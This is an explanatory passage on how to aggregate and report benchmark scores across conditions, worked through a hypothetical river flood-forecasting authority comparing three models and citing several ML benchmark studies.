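Different regimes can need different metrics. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of data sets in which conditions change between training and use, varies its metric by data set. For photos from wildlife cameras, it uses a score that gives rare species as much weight as common ones, because rare species matter most to conservation. For maps of poverty, it measures how well predictions match the truth in towns and in the countryside, and reports the lower figure. For product reviews, it reports the accuracy that the model exceeds for nine out of ten users.

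For floods inside the recorded range, the authority uses the mean absolute error of the forecast level in centimetres, which helps the officer estimate which streets will flood. For floods above it, the main question is whether to evacuate, so the authority deducts 10 points for each missed warning and 1 for each false alarm. It scores every day of the test period, including the dry ones, because otherwise a model that always predicts disaster would score best (the forecaster's dilemma).

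In *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) warn against combining conflicting metrics within one task, because the best forecast depends on the metric. Suppose the river has a 90% chance of reaching 2 metres and a 10% chance of reaching 5. A forecast of 2 metres minimises the expected absolute error, while a forecast of 2.3 metres minimises the expected squared error. A modeller scored on both can't tell which forecast the authority wants.

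### A baseline and a ceiling

The baseline should be the best forecast that takes no skill. For a river, that is probably "tomorrow will be like today". *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, also uses a baseline that repeats the last observed value. On the molten salt reactor, only one method had a higher average score than this baseline.

Halady and colleagues found an equally simple baseline for models that learn an image task from one worked example. The baseline returns the example's answer unchanged, whatever the new picture shows. Only two of the six models beat it at outlining the objects in a picture, and none beat it consistently at estimating distances.

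The ceiling is the best result anyone could reasonably expect, which is rarely zero error. The authority puts a second gauge beside the first and finds that the two differ by 5 centimetres on average, so a smaller error would mean little. With $b$ for the baseline's error, $c$ for the ceiling's and $e$ for the model's, the score is

$$s = 100\,\frac{b - e}{b - c}$$

When the gauge is faulty, the record is long and the flood is inside the range, the baseline is off by 55 centimetres and Model G by 12, so Model G scores 100 × 43/50 = 86.

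The same formula works for warnings. If the test period has four floods above the range, the baseline misses the first day of each and raises a false alarm the day after it ends, for a total of 44 penalty points. Even a forecast made with the rain that actually fell raises four false alarms, so the ceiling is 4 penalty points. In the hardest regime, Model G misses five days and raises ten false alarms, which adds up to 60 penalty points and gives the score of −40.

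Many benchmarks leave out the ceiling and divide the improvement by the baseline alone, which inflates scores on tasks with a low baseline. Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *1GC-7RC*, had AI agents train small models on seven tasks and averaged the improvements calculated this way. The next table shows three results for the leading agent, Claude Opus 4.7. The last column is recalculated with 100% accuracy as the ceiling.

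| Task | Baseline accuracy | Agent's accuracy | Gain divided by baseline | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 34.3% | 69.0% | 101% | 53% |
| Classifying land from tables | 80.6% | 97.0% | 20% | 85% |
| Classifying news texts | 79.3% | 92.1% | 16% | 62% |

The agent eliminated a larger share of the errors on the land task than on the images, but the images count five times as much and supply 48% of its total score across all seven tasks. If every task were scored by the share of errors eliminated, Claude Opus 4.7 would stay first, but GPT-5.5 would overtake Claude Sonnet 4.6 for second place.

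*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports the same problem on Procgen, a set of 16 games. Researchers had divided scores by those of a standard method, which let a few games dominate the mean. The paper recommends scaling scores by each game's estimated minimum and maximum instead.

Dividing by a baseline does less harm when the scores are errors and the organisers take a geometric mean, as Shchur and colleagues do. Then replacing the baseline can't change the order of the models, unless a ratio reaches the limit of 0.01 or 100. WhatIf-Bench adopted this method in October 2026.

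### Limits and missing results

The authority clips every score from each run to between −100 and 100 before averaging, so that one diverging run can't determine the result. The lower limit has to be well below the baseline, because a floor at zero made one of the Virtual Cell Challenge's metrics irrelevant.

A suite also needs a rule for missing results, and leaving them out is usually the worst choice. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited tests of cybersecurity knowledge and found one that ignored unreadable answers. Only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers were readable, and both were correct, so the model scored 100%. Counting the unreadable answers as wrong gives 0.2%, which is not a much better measure of what the model knows. With standard settings and a more tolerant reading of the answers, the model scored 70.9%. A benchmark should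 therefore report how many results are missing and how it counts them.

Wyder and colleagues' suite applies a penalty of −100, which discourages developers from skipping hard tasks. Shchur and colleagues instead give a failed run the baseline's result. This rule suits the river authority, because an officer without a forecast would use today's river level anyway.

This rule would reward Model G for giving no forecast when it would probably be wrong. If it gave none in the hardest regime, its score there would rise from −40 to 0. That would be a real improvement, provided the officer notices the missing forecast and checks the river.

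### Hidden test data

The authority withholds the test years and limits how often developers can submit, since precise feedback let competitors in the Lorenz contest tune their entries to the hidden answers. If its river levels are already public, a pretrained model may have been trained on them. Shchur and colleagues have this problem because all their data are public. They rely on developers to declare each model's training data sets, and see no other practical option for a public benchmark. The authority can instead collect forecasts before each day's level is known. But a year may pass without a large flood, so it needs the withheld records as well.

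The authority should also let developers retrain on the full training record once they have finished tuning. *Accelerating HEC-RAS* (2025) tested a learned river model on the Mississippi flood of 2011, which was not in its training data. The forecast depended heavily on which data the model had trained on. In one case, it failed badly after the researchers had merely set some of the training data aside for validation, as is normal practice.

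### Repeated runs

Agarwal and colleagues measured how much results vary between training runs in reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. They trained five methods 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from the results. Most published comparisons on these games used three or five runs. In samples of that size, the median score varied so much that a method that appeared to beat another may have been worse. Estimating the median reliably took 50 to 100 runs.

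The authority can afford five. In the hardest regime, Model H scores 16, 9, 4, −3 and −6, with a mean of 4 and a standard error of 4. We can't tell from these scores whether Model H is better than the baseline there.

More training runs would settle how Model H does on these four floods, but not how it would do on others. To estimate how much a comparison depends on the choice of tasks, Shchur and colleagues use the bootstrap. They draw 100 tasks at random from their 100, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculate the comparison. They repeat this 1,000 times and take the range of the middle 95% of the results. The authority could do the same with floods, though with only four the estimate would be rough.

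### Three models, four rules

These are the mean scores over five runs:

| Gauge | Record | Flood | Model G | Model H | Model J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Long | Inside range | 92 | 94 | 60 |
| Good | Long | Above range | 80 | 45 | 35 |
| Good | Short | Inside range | 84 | 86 | 50 |
| Good | Short | Above range | 70 | 34 | 30 |
| Faulty | Long | Inside range | 86 | 88 | 45 |
| Faulty | Long | Above range | 70 | 25 | 30 |
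| Faulty | Short | Inside range | 58 | 64 | 40 |
| Faulty | Short | Above range | −40 | 4 | 22 |

The choice of rule determines which model wins.

| Rule | Model G | Model H | Model J | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 62.5 | 55.0 | 39.0 | G |
| Worst regime | −40 | 4 | 22 | J |
| Mean rank | 1.75 | 1.63 | 2.63 | H |
| Exclude models below the baseline anywhere, then take the mean | excluded | 55.0 | 39.0 | H |

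In the plain mean, Model G's good results elsewhere offset its failure. The mean rank ignores the size of the differences. With a good gauge and a long record, Model H beats Model G by 2 points on floods inside the range and loses by 35 points on floods above it, but each difference counts as one place in the ranking. Adding a fourth model could also change the order of the first three, as on HELM MMLU.

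The exclusion rule stops a model from offsetting a real failure with high scores elsewhere, but it also lets a tiny difference disqualify a model. Model H passes with a score of 4, and five more runs could put it below zero. Model J would then win because it would be the only model left.

The same thing would happen on real benchmarks. This rule would exclude four of the seven agents in Kampa and colleagues' mean results. One of them, Kimi K2.6, had an error of 0.3848 on the forecasting task against 0.384 for the baseline, while its own runs varied by 0.0115. On the Lorenz system, no method beat the average on the short forecast from 100 noisy steps, so the rule would have excluded all thirteen methods. The rule works better if it excludes only models that are clearly worse than the baseline, for instance by two standard errors.

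The authority can settle part of the disagreement by using the length of each station's record, which it knows in advance even though it may not know which gauges will fail. At stations with long records, Model G wins under all four rules, with a mean of 82 and a worst score of 70. At stations with short records, Model H wins under three of the rules and Model J has the highest worst score. If the authority can run two models, the choice of rule matters only for the stations with short records.

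### The cost of looking at the worst regime

Researchers still commonly report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group of test cases, because an average can hide severe failures. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports it for Waterbirds, a test of bird images pasted onto new backgrounds. The classifier was right about 97.3% of land birds shown on land but only 56.5% of water birds shown on land. It had evidently learned to rely partly on the background. In the same paper, a toxic-comment filter let through only 44% of the harmless comments that mention Black people.

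The drawback of using the lowest score is that it is noisy, because it comes from a fraction of the test data. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) compares ten methods on FMoW-WILDS, a benchmark for classifying what satellite images show in five regions of the world. Over five training runs, accuracy on the worst region had a spread of about 1.5 points on average, compared with 0.6 for overall accuracy. Standard training tied for eighth in overall accuracy but came third on the worst region, 0.01 points ahead of the next method.

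On a wildlife data set with many camera locations, the researchers left out the worst-location score because it was too uninformative. They instead reported the average over the 35 locations with at least 50 photos. This average is steadier, but it ignores the locations with few photos, where a failure is hardest to detect.

The worst score also tends to fall as the number of regimes grows, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model's true score is 50 everywhere and each measurement has a standard error of 10. The lowest of 8 measured scores will be about 36 on average, and the lowest of 32 about 29. Dividing a regime into smaller parts can't raise the worst score, because the model must score at or below the regime's average on at least one part.

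The winner can therefore depend on how the organisers define the regimes. If the authority had grouped floods inside the range with floods above it, it would have had four regimes, each scored as the average of two scores. The lowest regime score would be 9 for Model G, 34 for Model H and 31 for Model J, so Model H would win instead of Model J. No model would be below the baseline in any regime, so Model G would win under the exclusion rule.

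Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, studied this with 4,800 groups of images, made by redrawing 240 kinds of subject in 20 styles each. The ranking of training methods changed as the groups became more varied. They propose averaging the scores of the worst few groups instead of taking the single worst, and found that tuning models by this average gave better worst-group accuracy when there were many groups. Averaging the two worst regimes gives 9 for Model G, 14.5 for Model H and 26 for Model J, so Model J still ranks first, but the result depends less on one score.

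### The cost of discarding the extremes

The interquartile mean pools all runs on all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, and averages the rest. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it because a few very high scores can't dominate it, as they can the plain mean, and because it needs far fewer runs than the median to give a reliable estimate. They also point out that zero scores on almost half the tasks would severely lower the interquartile mean but leave the median unchanged.

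The interquartile mean remains common in reinforcement learning. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses it as the headline score on the 26 Atari games, where programs can reach several times the human score on a few easy games. The paper also lists the results for each game. *KernelGenBench* (2026), a speed benchmark for code, also defines the interquartile mean but reports geometric means in its main tables.

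It would be a bad choice for the river authority. With eight regimes, it drops the two lowest and the two highest scores, which gives 76.0 for Model G, 57.3 for Model H and 37.5 for Model J. Model G's lead is larger than under the plain mean because its score of −40 is dropped, and a score of −100 would give the same result.

Discarding the top and bottom quarters of scores makes sense if extreme scores are accidents of single runs, but often those quarters contain nearly all the runs of particular tasks. In *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lim, Sha and colleagues (2025) found that nearly all runs of the Atari games Boxing and Krull were in the top quarter, and nearly all runs of Private Eye and Seaquest were in the bottom one. A developer could therefore stop working on the hardest games without lowering the overall score.

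Lim and colleagues also split the games into the 13 on which earlier programs had done well compared with people and the 13 on which they hadn't. The program with the highest plain mean scored 1.46 overall, where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. Its average was 21 times higher on the first half than on the second, which works out to about 2.8 and 0.13. On the second half, it did worse than every program they compared it with.

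*SUN* (2026), a study of how programs explore mazes and other environments, shows how much the choice of summary statistic can matter. One version of the method collapsed in some runs of the two hardest mazes, and it ranked second by the interquartile mean but fifth by the median. The paper cites this difference as a reason to prefer the interquartile mean, since it describes typical performance. That is reasonable for comparing research ideas, but someone who needs a program that never collapses would want the failed runs to count.

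Agarwal and colleagues suggest a second measure, the optimality gap, which is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target. It gives no credit for results beyond the target. With a target of 50, the gaps are 11.3 for Model G, 11.5 for Model H and 12.3 for Model J. By this measure, the three models are almost equally far from reaching the target on every score. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports both measures.

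### Scores that count the same ability twice

Redundant scores give extra weight to whatever they all measure. Suppose the authority tests floods inside the range at seven lead times, from one to seven days, but tests floods above the range only one day ahead. It then has 28 scores for the first kind of flood and 4 for the second. If each model scores the same at every lead time, Model H now averages 76.0 and Model G 75.6, although neither model has changed.

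The simplest remedy is to average related scores before computing the overall average. With one average per regime, Model G leads again by 62.5 to 55.0. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests programs on altered versions of Atari games and averages the versions of each game before combining the games. Shchur and colleagues avoid the problem when choosing tasks by not including the same data set at several forecast lengths.

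Redundancy is harder to recognise when the tasks look different. Berriche and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, to the scores of ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. A single sum explained 95% of the variation between the models. They conclude that most of the tasks separate strong models from weak ones without measuring distinct skills.

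That is a good reason to give the tasks less weight in an average, but not to delete them. As with the language-model leaderboards, such a strong pattern can come from comparing models of very different quality, and it can hide one model's failure on one task.

### What many scores cost

With three models, eight regimes and five runs of each combination, the authority may have to train models 120 times. Two more yes-or-no conditions would raise that to 480. Shchur and colleagues offer a 20-task subset for use during development, which ranks models much as the full 100 tasks do. It can't replace the full set, because it may miss the one task on which a model fails even if it preserves the ranking.

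More scores also make chance findings more likely. If two models are equally good in every regime and the authority tests each regime for a difference at the usual 5% level, it has a 34% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference in eight independent regimes, and an 81% chance in 32. It should decide in advance which comparisons matter, and treat differences in any others as suggestions to check on new data.

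Finally, more scores give developers more results to quote selectively, as with Models A and B. Model J's developer could truthfully call it the best model in the hardest conditions, even though it has the lowest mean. Honest researchers have this problem too, since *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* found that the apparent best algorithm depended on the metric, the data and the amount of tuning. The authority should therefore announce its main score and weights beforehand.

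### Why a radar chart's area misleads

A radar chart, or spider plot, shows a profile as a polygon. Each score is a distance from the centre along its own axis, and lines connect neighbouring scores. The eye takes the polygon's area as a measure of overall quality. For $n$ scores $r_1$ to $r_n$, that area is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)\left(r_1 r_2 + r_2 r_3 + \dots + r_n r_1\right)$$

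Because the formula multiplies neighbouring scores, doubling every score makes the area four times as large. The order of the axes is arbitrary, but it also affects the area. If the axes follow the order of the table above, Model H's high and low scores alternate. Putting the four regimes with floods inside the range first places its high scores next to each other and increases its area by 46%. Model J, whose scores are more even, gains only 8%. Model G's −40 can't be plotted properly unless the centre stands for a negative number, which changes all the areas again.

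Halady and colleagues use radar charts more carefully than most. Each chart has one task and one metric, with a data set on each axis and a dashed line for the baseline, so a reader can compare the models axis by axis. A bar chart or a table would allow the same comparison without suggesting that the enclosed area means anything.

### A reporting checklist

The last check is whether the winner depends on the weights. With equal weights, Model G leads. If the hardest regime gets more weight and the other seven share the rest equally, Model H overtakes Model G at 25% and Model J takes the lead at 54%. The authority might also weight the regimes by how often they occur. Model H leads Model G once floods inside the range have more than 86% of the weight, which is realistic because floods above the record are rare. But floods above the record do the most damage, so the authority has to decide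 how to balance frequency against harm.

| Report | In the flood example |
|---|---|
| The full profile, with the number of missing results | All eight scores for each model, with none missing |
| The baselines, and the ceiling if there is one | "Tomorrow will be like today" scores 0, and the ceiling scores 100 (for levels, the 5 cm by which two gauges differ) |
| The spread over runs, and the number of test cases | In the hardest regime, Model H scores from −6 to 16 over five runs on four floods |
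| The aggregate with its formula, including clipping and missing results | Mean of eight scores, each run clipped to ±100, a missing forecast counted as the baseline: G 62.5, H 55.0, J 39.0 |
| The ranking under other reasonable weights | H leads if the hardest regime has 25 to 54% of the weight, and J leads above that |
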